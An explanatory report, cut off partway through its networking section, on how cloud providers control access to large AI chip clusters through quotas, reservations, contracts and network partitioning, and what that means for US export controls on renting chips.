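# How cloud providers control access to large clusters of AI chips, and what this means for export controls

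## What a rented AI cluster is and what export controls cover

Cloud companies own data centers full of AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, and rent out the chips' computing power over the internet, so the customer never takes delivery of any hardware. Renting spares AI developers the cost of building a data center. Developers in China have had another reason to rent, because the United States restricts sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies, yet for years those companies could rent the same chips in third countries. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a license for the larger rentals of this kind. How well any such rule works depends partly on the cloud companies, because a customer who wants thousands of chips wired together has to get them through the provider.

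### Renting the hardware

This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) provides the US government's standard definition: the customer obtains processing power, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including the operating system, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. An engineer who rents a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) logs in remotely and uses it much like a local machine. The provider pays for electricity and cooling, replaces failed parts, runs the network, meters use and can disconnect the customer.

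Mell and Grance divide cloud services into IaaS, platforms and finished software. The table applies these categories to AI and adds outright purchase for comparison.

| What the customer pays for | Who holds the chips | What the customer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, bought outright | The customer | Everything, including where the chips go next and who uses them |
| Rented chips (IaaS) | The provider | Operating system, software, data, and what model to train or run |
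| A managed training platform | The provider | Training code and data, perhaps some settings; the provider runs the servers and operating systems |
| Use of a finished model | The provider or the model's developer | What to ask the model, and a few settings |

There is no sharp line between renting chips and using a managed platform. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts some platforms as "compute providers" if customers have enough freedom in how they use the hardware, and excludes services that offer only a preconfigured model. This distinction is sensible for export controls because a customer who rents chips can train a new model, download it and run it elsewhere, while a customer who pays for a finished model gets only its answers. Once a customer has downloaded a model, the provider's ability to cut off access is much less useful.

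"The provider" may also be several companies. One can own the building and supply the power, another can own the servers, and a third can hold the administrator passwords. The customer who signed the contract may also let someone else use the machines. The US Commerce Department acknowledged this in January 2025 when it split its authorization scheme for data centers in two, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A rule aimed at "the data center" therefore has to specify which of these companies must comply.

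The largest cloud providers, which Heim and colleagues call hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. For these companies, AI chips are one product among hundreds, alongside databases and web hosting. A newer group of companies, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, mainly rents out GPUs. The two groups do business with each other (Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024), so a company that rents out a cluster may itself be renting it from another provider. The GPU specialists tend to rely on fewer, larger customers, so refusing one probably costs them more. This matters if a control depends on the provider's willingness to refuse customers.

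### When chips become a cluster

Chips form a cluster only if a fast network connects them. Training a large model takes many steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data or its part of the model, and then the chips combine their results. With the usual methods, no chip can start the next step until the results have been combined. A thousand chips, each in a different building and linked by ordinary internet connections, would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another's results.

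Large models also need many chips because a single chip has too little memory to hold them. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU that went on sale in 2022 and is still the usual unit of comparison, holds 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, enough to fill 25 H100s. Training also stores other values for each parameter, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes. That would fill 200 H100s, each holding only part of the model.

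Serving a model to users depends less on linking many chips together than training does. The chips that hold one copy of the model need fast links among themselves, but a second copy can answer other users without exchanging anything with the first. A company with millions of users needs many chips in total, but it can spread them across several sites or providers. A limit on large linked clusters would therefore restrict training more than serving, because a customer who only wants to serve a model can more easily stay under it.

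Why developers want so many chips is a matter of arithmetic. The computing work that goes into a model, its training compute, is

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds.

The third term allows for the time that chips spend waiting or moving data. Suppose a customer rents one server with eight H100s for 30 days. Each chip has a peak of about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Assume that the run achieves 40 percent of that, a fairly typical figure. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, and

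8 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations.

Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for US cloud providers to report a foreign customer's training run. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported that threshold because it was above the computation used to train any existing model and would cover the next generation. The eight-chip server would need about a thousand years to perform that many operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days if it could also sustain 40 percent of its peak speed. Large clusters often run below that level, and their speed depends heavily on the interconnect, the high-speed links between chips and between servers.

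### Which chips, which customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR mostly restrict transactions by requiring a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, rather than by banning them outright. BIS reviews license applications under a stated policy, such as a presumption of approval or denial. A license can also be required when goods move from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or change hands or use within one (an in-country transfer). The EAR cover certain foreign products that depend on US technology, including many chips made outside the United States, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia comes under US rules.

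Whether a supplier needs a license turns on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For AI chips, the first of these is a calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations: multiply two numbers, add the product to a third. Manufacturers' datasheets conventionally count each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the advertised speed. For the H100 that speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and

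1,979 × 8 = about 15,832 TPP.

The 16-bit calculation gives the same result, since the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. When the results differ, the highest one counts. The datasheet also lists speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Those speeds are twice as high, but BIS excludes them.

A chip falls under the strictest category of the 2023 rule if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, roughly TPP per square millimeter of silicon, is at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added the density test to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by combining a larger number of smaller chips.

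Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. For the eight-GPU server, it is about 126,700. BIS already used such sums before November 2026. Its regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them that August, required license applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in each item. The new rule on rented chips sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Dividing the threshold by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 758.

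Aggregate TPP is easy to compute, but it leaves out how long the chips are rented and how they are networked, both of which matter for training a model. Renting the same chips for a month or a year gives the same value. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million whether they are in one hall or a thousand separate offices.

The key list of destinations is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately. Under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications to send advanced chips to any of these places.

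Since 17 November 2023, the license requirement for advanced chips has depended on where the recipient is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Otherwise, a company could easily avoid the control by using a subsidiary abroad. The requirement covers companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It therefore applies to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the chips never leave Singapore. BIS had to restate this rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, after exporters had become unsure whether it still held, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

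BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a license to send them the items specified in their entry, often everything subject to the EAR. A Chinese AI company can be a covered company without being on the Entity List.

### Selling a good and selling a service

These terms were developed for things that move. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", and also covers cases such as releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country. When a company in Shanghai rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are, and the company sends in code and data and gets back results. Lawyers call this remote access, which means using the computing power of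 chips in someone else's data center without receiving the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside the EAR, because the provider shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user. Cloud computing was new at the time, and nobody was renting chips by the thousand to train AI models. The opinion did not restrict renting to ordinary commercial customers, but a provider that sent the customer controlled software along with the service would be exporting that software, and no US person could knowingly assist certain weapons programs, through a service or otherwise.

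After BIS began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, a covered company needed a license to receive them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how such a company could still use the same technology by renting capacity in third countries, some of them in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule is meant to close that gap for large quantities of computing power.

Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them. They worried less about a few advanced chips in Chinese hands than about chips being exported one by one and later combined. Once a chip is sold, the seller has little say over who owns it next and none over how it is used, though Heim and Egan concede in a footnote that a government can still punish diversion after the fact. A cloud provider can check its customers' identities, see from billing records how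 much computing each one uses, and stop the service at any time. These advantages depend on the provider acting on them, and a provider that never asks who its customers are won't know when to cut one off. A customer turned away by one provider can also try another, or try to buy chips through a front company.

Cloud providers already ration their large clusters because the chips are scarce and some customers commit fraud or fail to pay. Can whoever controls access to a cluster also limit who builds one?

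## How quotas, reservations and contracts limit what a customer can rent

A startup that opens a cloud account and wants to rent 8 H100s asks the provider to raise a limit on its account. If it later needs 512, it books them for fixed dates. If it eventually needs 8,000, it negotiates a contract, and the provider may have to build the data center first.

### Eight GPUs

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the startup tries to launch a server with eight H100s. The launch fails because AWS limits how much of each resource an account can use, and a new account's limit, or quota, for such servers is normally zero. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default of 0 for the P family of servers, which carry Nvidia's large GPUs, and for the Trn family, which carry Amazon's own Trainium chips. AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide,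 lists the same defaults for AWS generally. The startup could also try to rent spot capacity, which is spare servers that AWS offers at a discount and can take back at short notice, but AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists defaults of zero for spot requests too.

AWS counts these quotas in vCPUs, units of the ordinary processing power that comes with each server, and sets them separately for each region and server family. A server with eight H100s has 192 vCPUs, so the startup requests a quota of 192 in its chosen region. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* advises customers to name the server types they want when they describe their use case. Users report that AWS approves small increases automatically and has staff review larger ones. AWS warns that its support team may approve, deny or partly grant a request, and that an increase can take a couple of days. A partial grant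 may be of little use, because with 96 vCPUs the startup could launch six servers with one H100 each but not the eight-GPU server it wanted.

Other providers use a similar procedure, though the units differ. For H100s in Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines, a customer needs room under two limits, one for that GPU model in the chosen region and one for all GPUs in all regions, according to Google's *GPU quota*. The startup may therefore need two approvals to launch one server. Quotas for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, depend on the chip version and on whether Google may interrupt the work, according to *Cloud TPU consumption options*. *Requesting Quota Increase*, a guide from SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on several clouds, says that Microsoft Azure customers have to open a support ticket for most GPU servers and that Oracle customers enter the new limit they want and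 a reason for it. The guide says to expect a review to take a few days and suggests answering any emails about how the customer will use the chips, because this improves the odds of approval.

Crusoe, a smaller provider that specializes in GPUs, won't rent the startup even eight H100s this way. *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, Desai's help page for Crusoe's customers, lists the chips offered only under a contract called a Reserved Instances Purchase Agreement: the SXM versions of the H100 and A100, AMD's MI300X, and Nvidia's B200, B300 and GB200. If a customer opens a support ticket for one of these, Crusoe sends it to the sales team. A ticket for chips available on demand must give the organization, project, type and number of GPUs, and a brief description of the use, and support staff can approve it themselves.

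Crusoe rents out the PCIe version of the A100 on demand but requires a contract for the SXM version, which goes into servers whose GPUs have fast direct links to one another. Both versions are the same generation of chip, so age alone does not explain the difference. Crusoe seems to be reserving the servers best suited to large training runs for customers who commit to a fixed term.

### Permission without hardware

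Even if the startup gets its quota of eight, it may find that no server is free. Desai compares a quota to a credit card limit, which doesn't mean there is money in the account, and notes that a Crusoe customer with a quota of 128 H100s can be unable to launch a single machine. Raising the quota costs the customer nothing and reserves no hardware. The provider checks for free hardware only when the customer tries to launch.

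Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation*, in the August 2026 edition for Azure in China, draws the same distinction between quota, which is permission to deploy, and capacity, which is the infrastructure available in a particular place. Microsoft also has tools that search several regions and server types for an available machine, but it concedes in a post about them that they can't create capacity "when a datacenter is full."

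The startup can thus be refused for two largely unrelated reasons. A quota denial is a decision about the customer, even if software makes it. An "insufficient capacity" error means the provider doesn't have enough servers available, and any customer making the same request would get it. A shortage can keep a customer from getting a cluster for months without anyone having judged whether that customer should have one, and it ends when the provider installs more servers.

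Asking for 512 GPUs on demand makes both problems worse. The startup would need an AWS quota of 12,288 vCPUs, and it would need 64 servers to be free at the same time, preferably close together. Providers therefore sell reservations, committing to hold specified chips for a customer for a set period.

### Reserving 512

AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* explains how customers can reserve GPU clusters for short periods, in what AWS calls Capacity Blocks. A customer enters a server type, the number of servers, how long it wants them, and the earliest start and latest end it would accept. AWS then shows the available blocks and their prices, which depend on current supply and demand. The customer buys a block and uses its reservation number to launch the servers on the start date. Half an hour before the block ends, AWS begins shutting down any servers still running so it can clean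 them for the next customer.

One block can contain up to 64 servers, or 512 GPUs if each server has eight. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, all the accounts in one organization can together have at most 256 servers, or 2,048 GPUs, on any given date. A block can last up to 182 days. The startup can book up to eight weeks ahead and cannot cancel. AWS places the servers of a block close together on a fast network, which the next section covers.

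A new AWS customer probably cannot buy a Capacity Block on its first day. Servers in a block don't count toward the ordinary on-demand quota, but AWS Fundamentals lists separate quotas for concurrent Capacity Blocks, per account and per organization, each with a default of zero. If those defaults apply, the customer must request an increase before its first purchase. Once AWS raises the limit, the customer can buy blocks within it without another review.

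Google's version is called calendar mode. According to Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*, a customer can reserve up to 80 GPU servers, or 640 GPUs at eight per server, for between one and 90 days, starting at least 87 hours later. If the system accepts the request, Google approves it within a minute, so software must be making the decision. Google Cloud says these reservations don't use up quota, but it tells customers who can't use calendar mode that they may not be eligible, and directs them to their account team or to sales. For TPUs, the limit is 1,024 chips per request, according to Google Cloud's *Request a future reservation for up to 90 days (in calendar mode)*.

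Azure offers no equivalent for large clusters. Its customers can reserve many kinds of server themselves for as long as they like, but not the ND series, which is built for large GPU jobs. Microsoft's global documentation listed the same exclusion in February 2025. For the series that customers can reserve, Microsoft grants all of a request or none of it, so a request for ten servers fails if only nine are free.

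Together AI, another GPU specialist, sends customers to its sales team through a web form. Its page *Request your H100 GPU cluster* advertises reserved clusters of 16 to more than 100,000 GPUs.

The table compares the published limits. GPU totals assume eight GPUs per server, and the dates are those of the documentation.

| Provider | Most a customer can reserve without sales staff | Longest such reservation | When the customer must talk to someone | Documentation |
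|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 512 GPUs per block; 2,048 per organization on any date | 182 days | To raise a quota, through AWS support; no point of referral to sales given | AWS, September 2026 |
| Google Cloud, GPUs | 640 per request | 90 days | If ineligible for calendar mode, or for a larger or longer reservation | Google Cloud, October 2026 |
| Google Cloud, TPUs | 1,024 chips per request | 90 days | For reservations of one to three years | Google Cloud, August 2026 |
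| Microsoft Azure | None for the ND series | None for the ND series; no fixed term for other series | Support ticket for most GPU quotas | Microsoft, August 2026 (Azure in China); Microsoft, February 2025 (global) |
| Oracle | No figure in SkyPilot's guide | No figure in SkyPilot's guide | Support request, with a reason, to raise a limit | SkyPilot, undated |
| Crusoe | None for H100 SXM and newer Nvidia chips | None | For any number of those chips | Desai, undated |
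| Together AI | Reserved clusters start from a request form | Not stated | From 16 GPUs | Together AI, November 2025 |

An established AWS customer can reserve 2,048 GPUs from a web page, while a Crusoe customer has to negotiate even for one server. The difference probably has more to do with their businesses than with caution. AWS can sell a returned block of GPUs to someone else the same day. A provider with fewer customers takes a bigger risk when it holds expensive servers for someone who might leave.

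A reservation that the startup makes without speaking to anyone can support serious training. If 512 H100s run for 182 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform

512 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 15,724,800 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

about ten times the computation behind GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020. That is still only about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2023 executive order would have required reporting.

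The computing power a customer can rent also grows when these limits stay the same, because AWS counts servers, and each generation of server is faster. When AWS (2023) launched Capacity Blocks, the maximum was 64 servers with H100s for 14 days. AWS (2026) still sets the maximum at 64 servers, but a customer can now rent them for up to six months and can choose servers with B200s, each of which has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice that of an H100. A full block of H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 8.1 million, below the 12 million threshold of the November 2026 export rule, while a full block of B200s has about 18.4 million. A customer could cross the threshold by renting 42 B200 servers through the ordinary purchase page.

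### Signing for 8,000

For 8,000 H100s, the startup needs 1,000 servers. That is roughly four times AWS's limit for Capacity Blocks and more than twelve times what Google allows in one calendar request, so at this size and above the startup deals with salespeople.

Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* describes how to reserve a large GPU cluster. The startup tells its account team what type of server it wants, how many, where and for what period, and whether other projects in its organization may use the servers. Google then drafts a reservation request, which the startup checks and submits. Google approves the request within minutes. When the reservation begins, Google automatically raises the startup's quota if the quota is too low.

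That quick approval is a formality, because Google wrote the request and effectively made the decision when its account team agreed to draft it. In May 2025, Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type* described a slower process for future reservations, in which customers submitted requests and Google reviewed them within five business days. The quota completely blocked the startup when it wanted eight GPUs, but here Google just sets it to match the deal.

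Google's list of what a customer must provide for a reservation has more than a dozen items, including the maintenance schedule and the type of storage. It does not include what the customer will train or who owns the company. A salesperson may well ask about these things, and the provider may check the customer's identity separately, but the reservation can go through without that information.

Once Google begins provisioning reserved servers, the customer can't cancel the reservation and must pay for the servers from the start date, whether or not it uses them. If the reservation lasts a year or more, Google attaches a spending commitment and gives the customer a discount in return. According to Google Cloud's *About Cloud TPU reservations*, any TPU reservation of one to three years requires such a commitment, and customers can arrange one only through sales or an account manager. Crusoe's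 agreements have one part that sets aside the physical servers and another that fixes the price, and the customer can't launch anything until both are in place.

The sums explain why providers want these terms. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour, 8,000 GPUs cost

8,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $140 million a year,

or about $420 million over three years. A provider often has to buy the chips before most of that money arrives, and it may have to borrow to do so. If the startup fails after a year, the provider is left with a cluster that newer chips have already made less valuable. It can protect itself by asking for part of the money in advance and by insisting on a minimum term. CoreWeave's prospectus of March 2025 described contracts under which customers pay whether or not they use the capacity, typically for two to five years, and usually prepay 15 to 25 percent of the total.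 On the startup's contract, a prepayment of 20 percent would be $84 million.

Any provider carrying this kind of risk presumably also checks the customer's finances, because its lenders and shareholders would expect it to. Providers say little in public about how they do this. A credit check establishes who will pay, and it may involve looking at a parent company's accounts. A provider would also find out from those accounts if the parent was in Beijing, but a Chinese parent with strong finances would improve the result of the credit check.

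Providers may build the largest clusters for a single customer. Together AI offers clusters designed around a customer's project, and Microsoft's first large cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips served OpenAI. Spheron, a competitor that benefits if Azure looks inaccessible, argues that the OpenAI cluster gives a mid-sized customer no reason to expect even eight or 72 of the same chips. Spheron found no public way to request them from Microsoft other than the general capacity process and enterprise sales.

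With a cluster like this, the provider makes its decision about access when it signs the contract. After that, the customer doesn't have to get a new quota for each batch of servers or compete with others for free machines, and it decides which of its teams use the cluster and when. Google hands over some control even in a shared data center. For some of its newest servers, the customer gets access to every machine in the reservation and handles recovery from hardware faults itself. The provider can still suspend service for breach of contract, decline to renew, or refuse the next expansion. But cutting off a building's only tenant is costly, because the income stops at once and the provider may not find another customer for a cluster of that size.

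A government that wanted to control who gets the biggest clusters would therefore do best to have customers checked before they sign a contract. There are few such deals, and each takes weeks or months of negotiation between people who know each other. The contract can be signed a year or more before the chips are running. But the provider also stands to lose the most by refusing a customer at this stage, and a salesperson whose pay depends on the deal is a poor choice to investigate the customer.

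### Why providers turn customers down

Providers publish some of their reasons for setting quotas. AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* explains that quotas help keep resources available and stop customers from accidentally provisioning more than they need. Crusoe also describes quotas as a guard against runaway consumption. If a programming error launches a hundred GPU servers over a weekend, the customer has to pay for them and other customers can't use them.

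The scarcity of AI chips in the cloud is well documented. AWS varies the price of a Capacity Block with demand, and Google recommends reservations for resources that are hard to get. In a Microsoft support forum, the answer to *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* attributed the failures to high demand and supply-chain problems, and advised customers to request increases one to three months before they need the chips.

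The evidence on fraud is more indirect. Someone who steals a password or a credit card can rent GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and leave the victim or the provider with the bill. Cloudsoft's *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits*, an older post by a consultancy, recommends low limits as a precaution against this. AWS's default quota for the P family was then 128 vCPUs, enough for a server with eight GPUs. The default has since dropped to zero. Fraud could explain the change, but so could the shortage of chips, and AWS's quota pages don't give the reason. AWS also warns that new or little-used accounts may receive less than its standard quotas, which could be meant to prevent fraud, limit unpaid bills, or both.

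Providers' terms suggest that they worry about unpaid bills. Microsoft does not let free-trial and student accounts make reservations. AWS charges for a whole Capacity Block in advance and does not allow cancellations, so it has little reason to care whether the buyer will be solvent in six months. This may be part of why it can approve the sale automatically.

Providers also treat some customers better than others. An answer on Microsoft's forum recommended an Enterprise Agreement, a contract for large organizations, as the best route to restricted chips. Crusoe gives its bigger customers an account executive. When chips run short, providers probably favor customers who spend heavily or commit for years, though they rarely publish how they rank customers.

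Of the possible motives for these limits, legal compliance has the least support in these documents. AWS, Google and Crusoe don't mention export controls in their instructions for requesting quotas or reservations. The companies do have legal duties, including under US sanctions, but they can run compliance checks when a customer opens an account or signs a contract. An employee who reviews quota requests to protect the stock of H100s has no particular reason to ask where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so a customer's failure to get GPUs is no evidence that the provider has screened that customer.

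Quotas, reservations and contracts can even work against export controls, because they favor customers who have money, a record of steady use and a willingness to sign for three years. A provider that considered only its own risk would accept the foreign subsidiary of a large Chinese technology company, which may meet all three conditions, over a hobbyist or new startup, which often meets none.

### Refusals that nobody explains

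*Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* describes a customer's complaint that Microsoft had rejected every request and closed the support tickets without a reply. The answer listed several possible causes but did not establish which one applied, and it advised the customer to try other regions or a different type of subscription. In *Request GPU Startup classification + GPU quota for Azure ML training* (Onyango, 2026), a member of Microsoft's program for startups reported that his subscription showed no GPU servers in any region. He asked Microsoft to classify him as a "GPU Startup", a status he believed he needed before he could see the chips he wanted to request.

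TU Delft, a Dutch university, tells its staff that AWS usually handles a quota change in less than one working day, though the procedure varies by type of quota. The university's example concerns smaller GPU servers, so it doesn't show how AWS would treat a request for H100s. If Google denies a quota request, the customer might receive an email about the next steps and can apply again.

Some quota requests go wrong because the forms are hard to fill in. *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026), a set of AI prompts contributed to AWS's site for startups, calls the process complex and error-prone. Customers have to work out how many vCPUs they need in total and find the right quota code, since on-demand servers, spot servers and Capacity Blocks have separate quotas. One worked example on the site adds 112 and 64 vCPUs incorrectly, telling the customer to request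 at least 178 instead of 176.

These accounts are individual complaints and one university's experience, and people whose requests succeed seldom write about it. The major providers don't publish how many GPU requests they refuse or on what grounds, so outsiders can't tell whether providers treat similar customers alike. Some secrecy is useful, because a fraudster who knew the criteria could meet them. But a regulator relying on these reviews would need records of who asked, what the provider checked and why it refused any request.

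Quotas apply to an account, and often to a single region, so a startup refused in one region can ask the same provider for capacity in another. AWS adds up Capacity Blocks across all the accounts in an organization, so a customer can't get around the limit simply by opening more accounts there. But AWS can't combine the totals of two separately registered companies unless it knows they belong together. Such limits are good enough for rationing chips and containing mistakes, since few honest customers would set up a second company to get around them, but someone evading an export control might.

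A customer who collected 8,000 GPUs in batches of 512 would still not have the equivalent of one large reservation. The GPUs would be in 16 groups, probably in different buildings and perhaps with different providers, and the customer could connect them only through the providers' networks.

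## How the provider's network decides whether rented chips form a cluster

A customer who rents 64 servers with eight GPUs each has 512 chips, but the chips can train one large model together only if the servers exchange data quickly. The provider controls that speed because it installed the cables and switches, and it decides which servers a customer gets and which of them can communicate with one another.

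### From the rack to the next city

The fastest links join GPUs in the same server or rack. Nvidia's version, NVLink, joins eight GPUs in an H100 server, and each can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others, by Nvidia's figures. Blackwell, the next generation, doubled the speed and let up to 72 GPUs in one rack share the same NVLink network. For the Vera Rubin rack that followed, Nvidia first announced 3,600 gigabytes per second, but its specifications now list 3,000. AWS's equivalent, NeuronLink, joins up to 64 of its own Trainium2 chips.

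The hardware determines how many GPUs can share these links. AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists two sizes, with 36 and 72 GPUs. A customer who wants 144 has to rent two of the larger size and connect them over a slower network.

That slower network joins servers and racks within a data center. On an ordinary network, the operating systems of the sending and receiving machines both handle the data, which would delay the GPUs. AI clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads data directly from one machine's memory and another card writes it into the receiving machine's memory. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, has RDMA built in. Ethernet, the standard technology for offices and data centers, needs additions to support it. Nvidia, which sells equipment for both,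 argues that ordinary Ethernet suits traffic between users, servers and storage but performs poorly when many GPUs transmit at once. AWS uses its own Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which also bypasses the operating system.

Network suppliers usually quote speeds in gigabits per second in one direction. Nvidia quotes NVLink speeds in gigabytes per second (a gigabyte is eight gigabits) and adds both directions together. The table converts all speeds to gigabits per second per GPU in one direction.

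| Link | What it joins | Gigabits per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 | 8 GPUs in a server | 3,600 |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 8 GPUs in a server or up to 72 in a rack | 7,200 |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs in a rack | 12,000 |
| EFA, AWS servers with H100s or B200s | Servers in a cluster | 400 |
| EFA, AWS servers with B300s | Servers in a cluster | 800 |
| Nvidia's network cards for Vera Rubin | Racks in a cluster | 1,600 |
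| AWS's ordinary network, servers with B300s | Servers, storage and the outside world | About 38 |

Data thus moves about seven to 18 times more slowly between servers or racks than within them, depending on the hardware. The drop to the ordinary network is larger. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists a B300 server's bandwidth as 6,400 gigabits per second over EFA and 300 over the ordinary network.

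Distance between data centers causes delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, and *PowerScale* (2026) puts delays between distant sites at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Simulations in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) indicate that even distances of tens to hundreds of kilometers can leave GPUs waiting for data. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that the usual form of RDMA over Ethernet works inside a cluster but does not naturally extend over long distances.

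A company with enough money can improve the connections between its data centers. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. A customer renting servers in two of those data centers gets whatever connection Microsoft chooses to sell.

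### Joining and separating customers

When a customer launches 64 servers, the provider's software first chooses the physical machines. Each server connects to a nearby switch, and larger switches connect those switches to each other. Data crossing from one end of a hall to the other passes through more switches and competes with more traffic. Providers therefore try to place a training customer's servers close together, as AWS does with its Capacity Blocks. According to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026), software that schedules training jobs usually keeps each job within one region to avoid slow long-distance links.

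The 64 servers may share switches with other customers' machines, so the provider must then divide the network. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) describes how GPU clouds do this. On Ethernet, the provider can assign each customer a virtual network, or VLAN, and the switches deliver traffic only between servers on the same VLAN. CoreWeave, Oracle, AWS, Google and Microsoft instead separate customers with data processing units (DPUs), extra processors that handle a server's network traffic. On InfiniBand, the provider gives each customer's servers a partition key, and servers with different keys cannot communicate.

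To build the cluster, the provider puts all 64 servers in the same VLAN or gives them the same key. It can later add servers or split the group in two by changing those settings, without moving any cables.

A customer's ability to interfere with this depends on what it rents. In a virtual machine, the customer's operating system runs on top of the provider's software, which determines which GPUs and network cards the customer can use. With a "bare metal" server, the customer controls the whole machine, so the provider must enforce the separation in the switches or in a DPU. AWS has moved many of these functions into dedicated hardware called Nitro.

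Some providers put several customers on one server. Patel and colleagues recommend separating them with virtual machines rather than containers, which share an operating system and frequently have security flaws that let an attacker break out. CoreWeave once separated customers inside a shared cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to servers, but now gives each customer its own Kubernetes cluster.

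The provider also has to configure these controls correctly. Besides partition keys, InfiniBand has a key that stops unauthorized people from running the network's management software and another that protects the network's settings. Patel and colleagues found that many in the industry knew little about these keys and that Nvidia had published little documentation on them. They advise customers to require the keys in their contracts. If a provider is careless, a technically skilled customer might be able to get around the partitions, but it still could not add cables to the network.

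Providers isolate customers to protect them from one another, since a company's trained model may be its most valuable asset. This isolation would also help enforce export controls. Two companies that rent separately are normally placed in separate network partitions, even if their servers are in the same row. To combine the servers into one fast cluster, they need the provider to join the partitions, which gives the provider an obvious reason to ask how the companies are related. The servers can still exchange data over ordinary connections, so the strength of the control depends on how much slower training is without the fast network.

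### Synchronizing a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose the customer uses its 64 H100 servers to train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each server works on a different share of the data. After every step, each server has a list of gradients, numbers that indicate how to change each parameter to improve the model. At two bytes per number, the list takes up 140 gigabytes. Every server needs the average of all 64 lists before it starts the next step.

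One common way to compute it is to arrange the N servers in a ring. Each server divides its list into N pieces and passes one to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After N − 1 rounds, every server holds the finished total for one piece, and another N − 1 rounds distribute the finished pieces to everyone. Each server therefore sends

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × 140 GB,

or 276 gigabytes for 64 servers and close to 280 for larger numbers. It receives the same amount at the same time. Since 280 gigabytes is 2,240 gigabits, the exchange takes 0.7 seconds at 3,200 gigabits per second, the EFA speed of an H100 server.

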